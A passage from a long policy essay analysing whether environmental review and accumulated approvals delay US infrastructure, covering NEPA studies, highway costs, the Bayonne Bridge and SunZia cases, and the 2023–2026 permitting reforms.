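The main rival explanation is that other factors cause the delays blamed on NEPA. In *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025) call it a myth that federal reviews cause most project delays and failures. They also reject the belief that opponents routinely use environmental laws to fight new infrastructure. Others who share this view attribute delays to understaffed agencies, poor coordination between offices, the demands of other laws, and applicants who change their plans or run out of money.

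The Forest Service has supplied much of the evidence, because it does so many reviews. John Ruple and his colleagues at the University of Utah examined about 40,000 of them. They found that most proceed predictably and that delays usually have causes other than regulation, according to the summary on the university's *Agency Action Permitting* page. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of "Delays"* draws on more than 40 studies and reaches a similar conclusion. One of those studies found that assessments and impact statements take up about a fifth of a Forest Service project's total planned time.

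The review's share, a fifth, is modest partly because the rest of the work is slow. If a review takes one year and thinning a forest takes four, the review is a fifth of the total, but nobody may cut a tree during that year. The Forest Service mostly manages land it already controls, so its experience may be a poor guide for a private company that has to pay interest while it waits.

The Center for Progressive Reform also quotes a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, which found that factors outside the NEPA process were "the cause of delay between 68% and 84% of the time", depending on the agency. These percentages measure how often people named an outside factor, not how long the delays lasted. If a project had three short delays over funding and one long delay over its impact statement, outside factors would account for 75% of its delays.

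Many agencies use the NEPA review as a framework for other required checks, such as those on endangered species or historic buildings. Pleune, who co-wrote the article on permitting myths, told a House committee that people therefore blame NEPA for duties that other statutes impose. If Congress repealed NEPA, the agency would still have to consult the wildlife service. This weakens the case against NEPA but not the case against accumulated approvals, because a builder waiting for five consents has the same problem whichever statutes require them.

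Staff shortages are similar. If two analysts have to write ten impact statements, the requirement and the shortage together cause the delay, and either hiring analysts or dropping the requirement would end it. It therefore makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the delay. It is more useful to compare the expense of hiring analysts with the harm that the reviews prevent.

When a project is waiting for several things at once, the slowest determines when it can start. If a wind farm needs three years to arrange financing and four to get through review, abolishing the review would bring construction forward by one year, not four. If the financing took five years, abolishing the review would save no time, even though the official record shows a four-year review. Financing can also depend on the review, because lenders may refuse to commit until the permit is safe, and then the two delays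 add up.

Review times differ between agencies that work under the same statute, so the text of the law alone does not set the pace. In the Council on Environmental Quality's 2020 count, the median time to a decision was 6.7 years at the Federal Highway Administration, 2.9 at the Forest Service and 2.3 at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. But these agencies also review very different projects, and a new highway through a city has more neighbours and needs more permits than a timber sale does.

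In the same count, an average of 58% of the time passes before the agency publishes a draft, 32% between the draft and the final statement, and 9% between the final statement and the decision. A shortage of staff could explain why most of the wait comes before the public has a draft to object to, but so could an agency's efforts to anticipate every objection. The dates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

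In *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, the most recent review of the evidence, Bagley (2026) concludes from several kinds of evidence that federal permitting substantially hinders construction. He thinks most of the burden comes from steps agencies and developers take to guard against losing in court. He also concludes that no existing study allows a reliable estimate of the burden's size, because projects differ in too many ways, projects that nobody proposes can't be observed, and officials might do much of the same work even if no law required it. That judgement seems right, and it is compatible with much of what the other side says about staff and coordination.

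The records are also of limited use for testing the theory of the anticommons, because they show how long reviews took but do not count vetoes or identify the causes of delay. The council lists each statement under one lead agency, although other federal agencies cooperated on 135 of the 221 draft and final statements published in 2024, according to Nicholson. The council's data do not show how many permits each project needed, who held them or who agreed last, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a project with ten approvers waits longer than a similar one with three.

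Salmon live in both rivers and the sea, so two federal agencies often have to review a project that affects them. Herrgott told Soraghan that one project saved eight months because both agencies did their reviews at the same time. Simultaneous reviews should be faster than sequential ones when the reviewers have time to spare, but this is one anecdote from an advocate of faster permitting.

The records do include some projects that may have stopped. The Council on Environmental Quality found that, as of June 2019, agencies had not issued decisions for 118 of the final statements from 2010 to 2018. Some decisions were only late, others were on hold, and in some cases the agency no longer planned to make one. These reviews had taken an average of 4.5 years to reach a final statement. In its report, the council does not explain what held up the decisions.

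## How approvals accumulated in US infrastructure, and what they cost

Histories of laws and projects can show details that the federal records leave out, such as who had to agree, what they wanted, and what a builder gave them in return for their agreement.

### Fukuyama's explanation

In a 2016 essay for The American Interest, Fukuyama starts with the Constitution. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress, the president can veto it, the courts can strike it down, and states and cities have powers of their own. In most parliamentary systems, the majority that passes the laws also runs the executive, so fewer people can block a bill. In an interview that Rinehart quotes, Fukuyama said the American system still worked tolerably for most of the twentieth century because the two parties overlapped. Since then the parties have moved apart, and interest groups have multiplied and become better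 organized. In Fukuyama's account, these two changes turned the old checks and balances into a vetocracy.

The political scientist George Tsebelis, whose *Veto Players* (2002) Fukuyama cites, explained why divergent aims matter so much. Suppose a country spends $5 billion a year on roads, and everyone with a veto accepts any change that brings spending closer to the amount they want. A president who wants $10 billion accepts anything between $5 billion and $15 billion. A House that wants $8 billion accepts up to $11 billion, so the two can agree on anything between $5 billion and $11 billion. Adding a Senate that wants $9 billion doesn't change that range, because it accepts up to $13 billion. But a Senate that wants $6 billion accepts only up to $7 billion, and one that wants $4 billion blocks every increase.

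Fukuyama sees the same pattern in local decisions about building. A new harbour or power line may serve the public, but it hurts some people, and American law lets many of them delay it. Anyone may sue under California's environmental review law, even anonymously. According to a study by lawyers that Fukuyama cites, established environmental groups file only 13% of these suits, and other government agencies file 11%.

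Fukuyama supports his claim that other countries do better with only a handful of comparisons. Litigation held up the deepening of Oakland's harbour from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, while Rotterdam deepened its own much faster. In Germany, one authority typically reviews a project in about six months, and opponents have one month to sue. But Berlin's new airport was years late, and Britain, where the government faces few vetoes, argued for years about a runway at Heathrow. Fukuyama also blames Republicans in Congress for refusing since the early 1990s to raise the fuel tax that pays for highways, and a lack of money can stop a road from being built even when nobody has to approve it.

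The Constitution also contained all these checks in the early 1960s, when states were building interstate highways quickly. Many of the powers that now delay construction come from about a dozen statutes that Congress passed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the parties still overlapped and could agree. Polarization has since made it hard for Congress to cut those powers back.

### Why checks are easier to add than to remove

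After a bridge collapses or a scandal breaks, people can name the harm and the check that might have prevented it, and whoever adds that check gets the credit. The delays come later, a few weeks at a time, on projects that nobody has proposed yet. Officials have less reason to remove a check, because whoever does will take the blame for the next accident. The check also gains defenders. Consultants are paid to write environmental reviews, and people like the attorney in Redwood City learn to use the review as a bargaining tool.

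Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan called this the regulatory ratchet in *Going by the Book* (1982). They interviewed inspectors, officials and managers of regulated firms, and found that agencies tightened rules after accidents and seldom loosened them. The interviews are good evidence of how officials think, but weaker evidence that rules are never removed. Congress had just removed many rules on airlines and trucking.

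The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) why the defenders persist. A group that earns 1% of a country's income bears only about 1% of the loss when it blocks something useful, but keeps all of its own gain. Such groups take a long time to organize and rarely disband, so they accumulate in a stable country decade after decade. Olson noted that Germany and Japan, where war and dictatorship had destroyed many such groups, grew much faster than Britain after 1945. But ruined economies tend to grow quickly while they rebuild, and growth rates are a very indirect measure of how many people can stop a bridge from being built.

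Even a reform can add to the accumulated requirements. In *Kludgeocracy in America* (2013), the political scientist Steven Teles compares each veto point in Congress to a toll booth, where somebody lets a bill pass in return for an exemption or an extra programme, which makes the bill more complicated. Teles supports this with examples from taxation, health care and schooling, which he selected because they fit his argument.

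Nicholas Bagley's *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) adds that both parties have reasons to like procedure. The left hopes it will stop business from capturing agencies, and the right hopes it will restrain government. His paper is a legal argument with examples. None of these writers counted the approvals a typical project needed in 1960 and in 2000, which would be the most direct test.

### What happened to the price of a highway

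Interstate highway spending provides the closest thing to a measurement of these costs. *Infrastructure Costs* (Brooks and Liscow, 2021) divides each state's spending on new interstates by the miles it opened between 1958 and 1993. Interstates suit this comparison because planners had settled most of the routes by the mid-1950s and miles of interstate are fairly similar. In 2016 dollars, a mile cost $8.5 million in 1958–1963. By the mid-1980s it cost about $16 million more, or roughly three times as much. The American Economic Association's *The cost of building highways* (2023) gives a fourfold rise because it compares the late 1950s with the early 1990s.

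Brooks and Liscow tested several ordinary explanations and found that they account for little of the rise:

- States did not simply leave the hardest miles until last. Allowing for slopes, water and population density barely changes the increase.
- Wages and the prices of materials hardly rose faster than inflation. Three measures of construction pay together explain $0.35 million of a $5.9 million increase.
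- Land and preliminary engineering never took more than 28% of spending in any year, and their share was falling.

States were building more elaborate highways. They built almost no noise walls before the early 1970s and steadily more afterwards. From 1970, the share of miles with elevated sections was 28% higher than before, and routes deviated 17% more from a straight line. In suburban Detroit, the state built one leg of Interstate 696 in the 1960s with little opposition. The next leg would have split a largely Jewish community, which fought it for decades. To settle the dispute, the state sank the road below ground level, built three 700-foot plazas over it, added noise walls and footpaths, and hired a rabbi as a consultant. That leg, built in the 1980s, cost three times as much as the first.

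Interstate 696 was built, so any loss came from expensive concessions. The federal government paid 90% of the cost of an interstate, which made concessions easy for states to grant. A state that settled a dispute by promising a $10 million plaza paid only $1 million of it.

Brooks and Liscow attribute part of the national rise to "citizen voice", their term for the new statutes, the court rulings that let people enforce them, and the environmental and homeowners' movements that used both. Growth in incomes and house prices statistically accounts for 53% of the increase, and adding growth in court cases that mention "land use" raises the figure to 65%. They also found no significant link between income and highway costs before 1970 but a strong one afterwards, which is consistent with richer residents having gained a new way to get what they wanted.

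This remains an inference, and the 2023 version of *Infrastructure Costs* (Brooks and Liscow) still calls the evidence suggestive. The count of cases covers all land disputes, not just highway suits, and many other things grew over the same years. Richer people may also have wanted quieter, better-looking roads, which a government could have built without any lawsuits. But if that demand explained the whole increase, road costs should also have risen in other countries as they grew richer. Brooks and Liscow found no sign of this, though most of their foreign data came from developing countries. The number of governments per person, the study's closest proxy for the number of vetoes, explained no significant part of the rise.

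Other causes may matter as much. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2023) compared survey answers about how states buy road construction with what projects cost. Costs appeared to depend particularly on the capacity of the state's transport department and on how many contractors competed for the work. A more expensive mile of road can still be good value. *Does the US have an Infrastructure Cost Problem?* (Turner, Mehrotra and Uribe, 2023) found that the cost of interstates to their users fell by almost half between 1992 and 2008, because interest rates fell and more traffic used each mile.

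### Fifty permits for the Bayonne Bridge

The Bayonne Bridge joins New Jersey to Staten Island across a channel that leads to major container terminals. Its roadway left 151 feet of clearance, too little for the ships up to 200 feet tall that would soon come through an enlarged Panama Canal. In December 2010 the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey decided to build a higher roadway within the existing arch, with 215 feet of clearance. The project needed about 50 permits from 20 agencies, according to *The Bayonne Bridge* by LoBuono (2018), an engineer who worked on it.

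The Coast Guard led the environmental review because the bridge crosses navigable water and needed an amended bridge permit, according to PortNews' *USCG announces DEA for the proposed Bayonne Bridge modification*. The other federal bodies on LoBuono's list include the Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency and the agencies for wildlife and marine fisheries. The bridge qualified as historic in both states, and the list includes both states' preservation officers. It also includes each state's environmental and transport departments, several New York City departments, the city of Bayonne, Hudson County and the county sheriff.

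The review began in August 2011 and was due to finish, along with the permits, by mid-2013. The engineers finished the final design in December 2012. If they had worked at the same pace with no permits to wait for, construction could have started perhaps six months sooner. Construction then fell behind schedule by at least as much. The old roadway was due to be out of the ships' way in 2016, but the first lanes of its replacement did not open until February 2017.

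The Bayonne Bridge project may have been luckier than most. In March 2012 the Port Authority asked for faster approval under a new order from President Obama, according to Bridge Design & Engineering's *Expedited approval sought for Bayonne Bridge scheme* (2012). The Port Authority had also already committed $1 billion, so the project wasn't waiting for a lender. LoBuono gives no dates for individual permits, so it is impossible to tell which office answered last.

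The bridge is nonetheless a favourite example of excessive review. Fukuyama writes in his essay that the review took five years and filled 10,000 pages, figures that come from Common Good, a group that campaigns for quicker permits. The five years fit LoBuono's dates only if the count starts in March 2008, when the Army Corps began a cost-benefit study. Nettler (2014), in *Too Fast or Too Slow?*, puts the assessment at 5,000 pages. The Port Authority's director complained that the process was too slow, while others thought the agencies were rushing it.

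The project also provided people living near the bridge with noise limits, dust monitoring stricter than federal rules required, replacement windows and temporary hotel rooms.

### SunZia's seventeen years

SunZia is a 550-mile power line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona. Its developer, Southwest Power Group, conceived it in 2006 and hoped to switch it on in 2013, but construction didn't begin until September 2023. An interstate gas pipeline gets its route from one federal agency, but a power line needs the consent of every state, county and landowner it crosses, according to Heatmap's *The Long, Strange Success Story of America's Biggest Clean Energy Project*.

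| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2008 or 2009 | Southwest Power Group applies to the Bureau of Land Management to cross federal land |
| May 2011 | The Defense Department accepts the bureau's preferred route if part of it moves north |
| May 2012 | The Defense Department withdraws its support, citing missile tests |
| June 2013 | The bureau publishes its final impact statement |
| May 2014 | The two agencies agree that the developer will bury five miles of the line |
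| January 2015 | The bureau approves the route |
| September 2018 | New Mexico's utility regulator turns the project down because the route is too vague, but allows a new application |
| December 2020 | The developer asks the bureau for a different route |
| May 2023 | The bureau approves it |

Most of these dates come from *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*, a timeline from the New Mexico senator's office that gives him much of the credit and reports that the line is now fully operational. The date of the first application is uncertain, since Heatmap gives June 2008 and Bloomberg Law's *SunZia Project Shows Bottleneck Risk in US Clean Energy Shift* (2023) gives September 2009.

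Together, the two federal reviews took between eight and nine years, a little over half the time from the first application to the start of construction. The Defense Department's reversal caused some of that delay. Consent that an agency can withdraw is worth much less to a developer, who cannot safely spend money based on it.

The six years between the reviews are harder to classify, because the developer lacked a customer as well as a state permit. When it first applied, nobody had planned the wind farm that would fill the line. Pattern Energy, the company that promised to build one, became prominent in the project only after the state's refusal, and it announced $11.5 billion in financing in 2023. The dates are consistent with two explanations. The line might have had nothing to carry even if every permit had arrived in 2013, or an approved line might have attracted a wind farm years earlier,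 because investors avoid projects that may never get permission.

Access to land was a problem only in some places. Ranchers around the wind farm had organized to negotiate with developers, and most received payments that probably matched what they earned from ranching. They went to the state capital to support the project. The Tohono O'odham Nation in Arizona refused to let the line cross its land. That left the bureau with a route near poor, mostly Latino neighbourhoods in Tucson or one through the unspoiled San Pedro Valley, and it chose the valley.

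New Mexico's refusal led to a better route. Birdwatchers had feared that cranes would fly into the wires where the line crossed the Rio Grande. Researchers fitted birds with GPS trackers and found a safer crossing beside an existing power line. The new route also avoided the missile range, so the developer no longer had to bury any of the line. The local Audubon Society, which had opposed the old route, supported the new one. Socorro County, whose attorney had led the opposition, will receive about $1.8 million.

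In Arizona the developer mostly kept to its old route. The Tohono O'odham and the San Carlos Apache sued in January 2024, arguing that the government had never studied what the San Pedro Valley as a whole meant to them. A judge dismissed the case that June because the tribes had missed a six-year deadline, according to S&P Global (2024). An appeals court revived it in 2025.

### What the vetoes were for

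Highway engineers of the 1950s and 1960s could send a road through a city without much regard for the people who lived there, and they often chose poor or Black neighborhoods. Interstate 95 cut through Overtown in Miami, and Interstate 94 through Rondo in St Paul. The Department of Transportation has estimated that interstate construction displaced more than a million people. Residents of many cities fought back in what became known as the freeway revolts. Memphis residents took the government to the Supreme Court over a plan to run Interstate 40 through Overton Park. Their victory in 1971 made it easier for citizens to challenge an agency's decision, and the state never built the road through the park.

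*Freeway Revolts!*, by the economists Jeffrey Brinkman and Jeffrey Lin, uses a model of Chicago to attribute about a third of the freeways' effect on the decline of the central city to worse living conditions near the roads. Highway budgets left that loss out, so early interstates looked cheaper than they were. If a mile that cost the government $8.5 million also did $10 million of harm to its neighbours, and a later mile cost $24.5 million but did only $2 million of harm, the government's bill would have almost tripled while the full cost rose by 43%. Nobody has measured the harm well enough to say whether the real figures are similar.

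Harm that a review prevents is as hard to count as projects that nobody proposes. SunZia is unusual because both routes are documented, so people can compare them.

Consent may also matter for its own sake. A tribe that refuses a power line through a sacred valley has not misjudged the benefits and harms, and more money may not change its answer. Asking people for their views also tends to increase their trust in government, as Rinehart acknowledges despite his dislike of vetoes. But Fukuyama said in an interview with GZERO Media that people who see their government fail to build anything become more willing to support an authoritarian one.

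Whatever their purpose, the new powers work best for people who can afford lawyers. That would explain why highway costs began to rise with income after 1970, and it means that the neighbourhoods with the strongest historical claim to a veto may be the least able to use one. The poor districts of Tucson had no veto, but they escaped the SunZia line without going to court because the bureau had a duty to study its effects and found that it would add to the burdens they already had.

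The extra expense has not clearly produced a cleaner environment either. Liscow (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Getting Infrastructure Built* and judged American environmental outcomes "not particularly good". German law gives the public an extensive role early in planning, when opponents can still change a route cheaply, but only a narrow right to sue at the end.

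## What deadlines, page limits and court rulings have changed

Records of finished reviews show how long they took but seldom which part of the process caused the delay. A reform can be a better test of the cause because it changes only one part. If agencies write long documents out of habit, a page limit should shorten them. If they write them because they fear judges, a limit will mostly push material into appendices until the judges become less demanding. Since 2023, Congress has imposed limits and the Supreme Court has told judges to be less demanding, but other changes came at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

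### The 2023 limits on time and length

In June 2023 Congress amended NEPA through the Fiscal Responsibility Act, a law mainly about the federal debt ceiling. Agencies now have one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish an EIS. Excluding appendices, an assessment may be up to 75 pages long and an EIS up to 150, or 300 if the proposal is of "extraordinary complexity".

Zapatka and Landau compared the length of environmental reviews for energy projects before and after the Act, counting every 500 words of main text as a page. The median environmental impact statement fell from 260 pages to 212, and the mean fell from 317 to 269. Environmental assessments stayed about the same length, probably because most were already short enough. After the Act, 32% of impact statements were within the 150-page limit, another 33% were within the higher limit of 300 pages, and 35%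 were longer than that.

Agencies therefore seem to have responded, though the typical statement is still well over the ordinary limit. Zapatka and Landau caution that the link is only a correlation and that a proper test needs more reviews begun after the Act. They also did not measure appendices, where an agency worried about lawsuits would put whatever it cut. The median and the mean both fell by 48 pages, but an agency could achieve that without saving any work by moving 48 pages to an appendix.

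Shorter documents may not be quicker to produce. If biologists have to watch a site through two nesting seasons, they need two years whether they report the results in 20 pages or 200.

Nobody yet knows whether the deadlines work. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, 41% of the environmental impact statements finished in 2024 took two years or less, the same share as in 2022, before the Act. But any review that began after the Act passed and ended by December 2024 took at most 19 months, so it could not have missed the two-year deadline. Reviews begun under the Act could not miss the deadline until mid-2025, and records since then are sparse.

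Agencies will probably also evade some deadlines. A developer can ask a court to enforce them, but the court can only order the agency to finish its review, not to approve the project. A developer that will need the same agency's approval for its next project may prefer waiting to suing. An agency can also do some of the work before the review officially starts.

### Seven County and the end of the common rules

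The Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling of May 2025 tests a different explanation, that agencies are slow because they fear losing in court. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that licenses railways approved it after an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval, partly because it found that the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage.

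The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Judges must now defer to an agency's choice of which indirect effects to study, such as those of future projects or those in another region, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026). Agencies therefore have less reason to study everything in case a judge later finds an omission.

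If fear of judges is a main cause of delay, reviews that began after the ruling should be shorter and faster, but few full reviews begun since then will finish before 2027. The court record for 2025 shows no obvious change in how often agencies win appeals, though some of that year's decisions came before the ruling. Win rates are also a poor measure of deference, because opponents who know that judges have become harder to persuade will stop bringing their weakest cases, and agencies may win the same share of fewer cases.

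Seven weeks before the ruling, the government had withdrawn the regulations that governed how all federal agencies carried out NEPA. The Council on Environmental Quality had first issued them in 1978. Each agency now follows the statute and its own procedures, so it can drop steps that the common rules required.

This could also slow down projects that involve several agencies. The Interior Department has shared reviews of low-carbon projects with 12 other departments, according to Zapatka and Landau, and departments with different procedures may find it harder to produce one document together. They add that agencies have recently weakened their requirements for coordinating with each other and for considering comments from the public and Native American tribes. They think this could lead to more lawsuits and local opposition later. The withdrawn rules also contained the definition of a page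 that the two researchers used to test the page limits.

If reviews become faster in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the ruling, the withdrawal or the 2023 deadlines caused it. Staffing has changed too. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, estimates that the number of federal permitting staff has fallen by 20 to 30% since the start of 2025, according to WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026). In the simple queue model, if an office can decide ten requests a day and receives seven, each request takes a third of a day on average. If the office loses a quarter of its capacity, the average rises to two days. The average wait could therefore grow even if a reform removed a real cause of delay.

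### From the SPEED Act to a new law

On 18 December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196. Broadband Breakfast's *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025) reports that eleven Democrats voted for it and one Republican voted against it. The Senate wrote its own bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), and passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November 2026.

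The House voted 249 to 176 on 1 December to accept the Senate's bill, and President Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that most Democrats in Congress voted against the bill.

The two bills have much in common. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service for the first and on the law firm Cox, Castle & Nicholson for most of the second.

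| | SPEED Act, as the House passed it | BAAJA, now law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a NEPA review | 150 days | 150 days |
| Who may sue | New restrictions | Only those who show direct harm and objected in detailed comments |
| If the review is faulty | The court returns it to the agency but may not cancel the approval | The same, with 180 days to correct it, and work may continue |
| Agencies reviewing at the same time | The lead agency sets a schedule for the other approvals | Required where possible |
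| Dates for outstanding approvals | New deadlines for final decisions | 45 days for the decision after an EIS, 90 or 120 days for other federal permits |

The 150-day limit for filing suit replaces one that was usually six years. Opponents who want to stop construction tend to sue early anyway, so Cox, Castle & Nicholson expect the change mainly to reassure lenders. The new law also sends NEPA suits straight to an appeals court, which removes one round of litigation.

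The limit on remedies could matter more, because it reduces what an opponent can gain by delaying a project. Suppose a developer has borrowed $1 billion at 6% interest and a lawsuit would stop work for 18 months. The delay would cost $90 million in interest, so the developer might well pay $10 million to settle even a weak case. If work can continue during the suit, the opponent has much less to bargain with.

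But these limits do not cover claims under the Endangered Species Act or the main statute on the use of federal land, and Cox, Castle & Nicholson expect opponents to switch to those. Opponents could put more effort into the claims that can still stop a project, much as officers at the remaining checkpoints in Aceh raised their demands when other checkpoints closed.

The dates for outstanding approvals address a gap in the 2023 law, which set deadlines for the environmental review but not for the other permits a project needs. Agencies typically took 2.8 months to issue a decision after the final statement, so meeting the 45-day limit would by itself save only about six weeks in a process that takes years. The deadlines for the other permits could save much more, because one late permit can hold up a project that has all the others.

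For renewable energy on federal land, the law also sets deadlines for the period before the review. An agency has 30 days to decide whether an application is complete. If the project needs an environmental impact statement, the agency has 90 days from a complete application to announce the start of the review. These limits make it harder for an agency to meet a review deadline by delaying the official start, though officials can still defer a decision if they give the applicant a written list of next steps.

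Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026) lists concurrent review, where agencies work at the same time instead of in turn, among the late changes to the package. Concurrent review saves time if the agencies have spare capacity, which is doubtful after recent staff losses. An overloaded office facing a firm deadline may approve a project without looking closely, reject it as a precaution, or miss the deadline and wait to be sued.

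Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters that projects worth more than a trillion dollars have approval and funding and are "just sitting there because permitting is holding them up". The claim is hard to assess without a list of the projects. If he is right, now that the law is in force, many of them should start construction soon.

### The administration's own veto

These reforms speed up decisions when the government is trying to make them, but they help much less when it wants a project to fail, as has happened recently with offshore wind.

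In August 2025 the federal agency in charge of offshore energy stopped work on Revolution Wind, a wind farm already under construction, citing unspecified national security concerns. A court blocked the order in September. On 22 December the agency suspended Revolution Wind again, along with four other East Coast projects, for 90 days. The five had a combined planned capacity of about 5.8 gigawatts. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast* (2026) reports that courts let construction resume from January, but the developers got no compensation for the delay and no protection against another order. In the autumn of 2026 the administration asked courts to send several wind approvals back to the Interior Department so it could reconsider them.

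The developers already had the approvals they needed to build, so they didn't have to assemble scattered rights or wait for a slow office, and a page limit would have made no difference. In the parking lot model, cutting ten ticket sellers to one fills more spaces because the remaining seller wants to earn money, and it would not help if that seller wanted the lot empty.

An administration can also add a sign-off to stop projects that are still waiting for approval. In July 2025 the Interior Department required the secretary's office to approve every permit for renewable energy, even those for access roads. According to the Institute for Progress' *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* (2026), the requirement seems to have frozen reviews immediately, and several developers said they had not been told when their applications would move. The Federal Aviation Administration also stopped answering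 wind developers' requests for routine safety permits.

Presidents of both parties have used these powers. One approval for liquefied natural gas terminals took about 90 days under President Obama, 60 in Trump's first term and 300 to 500 under President Biden, who then paused new approvals in 2024. Biden also revoked the border permit for the Keystone XL oil pipeline. The Institute for Progress groups opportunities for obstruction into five stages: before the application, during it, during the review, in court and during construction. It argues that preventing obstruction at one stage does little if it remains possible at the others. For example, if Congress forbids an agency to revoke permits, the agency can ask a court to return them to it for reconsideration, or never issue them.

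Developers can sue over unreasonable delay, but these lawsuits are expensive and rarely succeed. The offshore wind companies did win in court, but Grist's *Congress has a plan to stop Trump's attack on offshore wind* reports that many developers took payments from the administration rather than keep fighting for their permits.

### What "project certainty" clauses try to do

The threat of cancellation also made it harder for Congress to agree on reform. A Democrat who wants wind farms has little reason to vote for faster permits if the president can cancel the ones he dislikes, and a Republican who wants pipelines has the same worry about the next president. Both bills therefore included "project certainty" clauses that restrict the government's power to withdraw an approval.

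The SPEED Act would have let an agency interfere with an approval only in cases such as fraud, a violation of the law, a court order or a specified new harm. It would also have stopped agencies from asking a court to send an approval back without the holder's consent, according to the text on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. But in the week of the vote, Republicans who oppose offshore wind won an amendment to let the administration keep blocking some wind projects. The wind developers' trade association then withdrew its support for the bill.

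BAAJA generally bars agencies from revoking, suspending or interfering with the approvals of fully permitted projects. As introduced in September 2026, it let a court restore the approval and award the developer delay costs plus 25 to 50% of what the developer had spent on the project. The version that passed also lets developers sue over a deliberate pattern of denials or delays against their type of project, and damages can be 50 to 100% of the expected construction cost.

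The prospect of compensation can persuade a developer to start a project, even if a court would never restore a cancelled permit. Suppose a wind farm would cost 100 to build and be worth 130 when finished, but there is a 40% chance that the government will stop it for good after the developer has spent 60. The developer would lose 6 on average, so it does not start. If it could rely on getting back half of what it had spent when the project was stopped, it would gain 6 on average and might go ahead.

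The new law may not make compensation that reliable. To prove discrimination, a developer must show that denials or delays for its type of project have risen substantially over the previous ten years' level, but agencies do not consistently keep such records. The ban on revoking permits has an exception for action "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation", which critics think could cover nearly anything. Under the bill as introduced, the money would come from the Judgment Fund, a general federal account for legal settlements, and not from the budget of the agency that broke the rule. The FREEDOM Act, a rival House bill that the Institute for Progress supports, would charge the agency instead and let a court appoint a contractor to finish an overdue review.

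Other critics think the clause is too strong. Texas Public Radio's *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (2026) reports that opponents say it would create "forever permits" that later administrations could not revoke or change. *Yes, the Permitting Bill Really Could Lock in Illegal Permits* (Sankar, 2026), written for the environmental law group Earthjustice, makes the same case.

The two criticisms are hard to reconcile. If the exception is broad enough for Trump to stop a wind farm, it is probably broad enough for a later president to stop a pipeline. Courts will have to decide how broad it is. Even if the clause binds every president equally, it would protect only projects that get permits, and the Trump administration decides which ones do for the next two years. Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, therefore expects the clause to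 lock in fossil fuel projects while clean energy makes little progress.

### Fewer lawsuits in return for an earlier say

Liscow proposes a trade similar to Germany's, in which opponents would lose much of their power to sue after an approval and the public would get a larger role earlier in the process.

Researchers found a better river crossing for the SunZia power line only after New Mexico had turned the project down, about ten years after the developer first applied. If the developer had worked with the birdwatchers from the start, it might have found the same crossing without the state first having to reject the project. Early talks would not have settled every dispute, though, because the Tohono O'odham did not want the line on their land at all.

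BAAJA carries out the half of this trade that limits lawsuits. Only people who submitted detailed comments may sue over a NEPA review, which also gives opponents a reason to object earlier. But the law does not make such comments easier to write. A national group with lawyers can write them, while neighbours who hear about a project late may miss their chance. Agencies may also have to answer longer comments with fewer staff.

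Tribes object more specifically to the new rules on historic sites. Agencies set the boundaries of a review and make their first findings before they involve tribes, according to Holland & Knight. A tribe that then misses a deadline can lose the right to have those findings reconsidered. Cox, Castle & Nicholson note that developers have sometimes paid to settle tribal objections over views of sacred landscapes, and that the new rules could weaken the tribes' position in such talks. These payments may seem to a developer like the price of a holdout and to a tribe like partial compensation for a real loss.

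Environmental groups disagreed about whether to accept the bill. The Natural Resources Defense Council supported its provisions on power lines, which Goldfuss put at about a quarter of the text, but objected that the rest rewrote environmental laws more than 55 years old. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists also thought the bill imperfect, but she preferred it to the existing system because an ageing grid is holding up many clean energy projects.

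A group offered Liscow's trade would also have to consider whether the government would keep its side. People can enforce a right to sue even against an administration that dislikes them, but an administration can cut back early hearings if they rest only on its own rules. After the common NEPA rules ended, agencies weakened their public comment requirements without needing a vote in Congress. A group that had given up its lawsuits in return for early hearings could have lost both. The trade would be safer for opponents if Congress wrote the hearings into law and let people sue when an agency skipped them, though that would keep some of the litigation the trade is meant to end.

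## Approval chains inside large organizations

Approvers inside a company or a government department usually share an employer, so a superior can overrule them or take away their sign-off. Nobody has to buy them out, sue them or wait for Congress to limit their powers. This should prevent gridlock, just as putting both ticket sellers under one owner solved the problem in the parking lot. An experiment in Pakistan, an audit of American weapons programmes and surveys of software teams suggest that work in such organizations eventually gets approved, but often late and at considerable expense.

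### Purchasing officers and auditors in Punjab

Purchasing officers in government offices in the Pakistani province of Punjab buy everyday goods such as paper and cleaning supplies. An auditor from the Accountant General's office has to approve the paperwork before the supplier is paid. The auditor can delay payment by asking for another document or leaving the file on his desk.

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) tested what happens when officers depend less on the auditor. Working with the provincial government, they randomly divided about 600 officers in 26 districts into four groups. The first group received cash they could spend without prior approval, and auditors could demand only the documents on a fixed list. The second group could earn a bonus for getting good value. The third group had both the extra autonomy and the bonus scheme,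 and the fourth had neither. Because the assignment was random, a difference in the prices the groups paid is unlikely to reflect a difference in the officers' honesty or skill.

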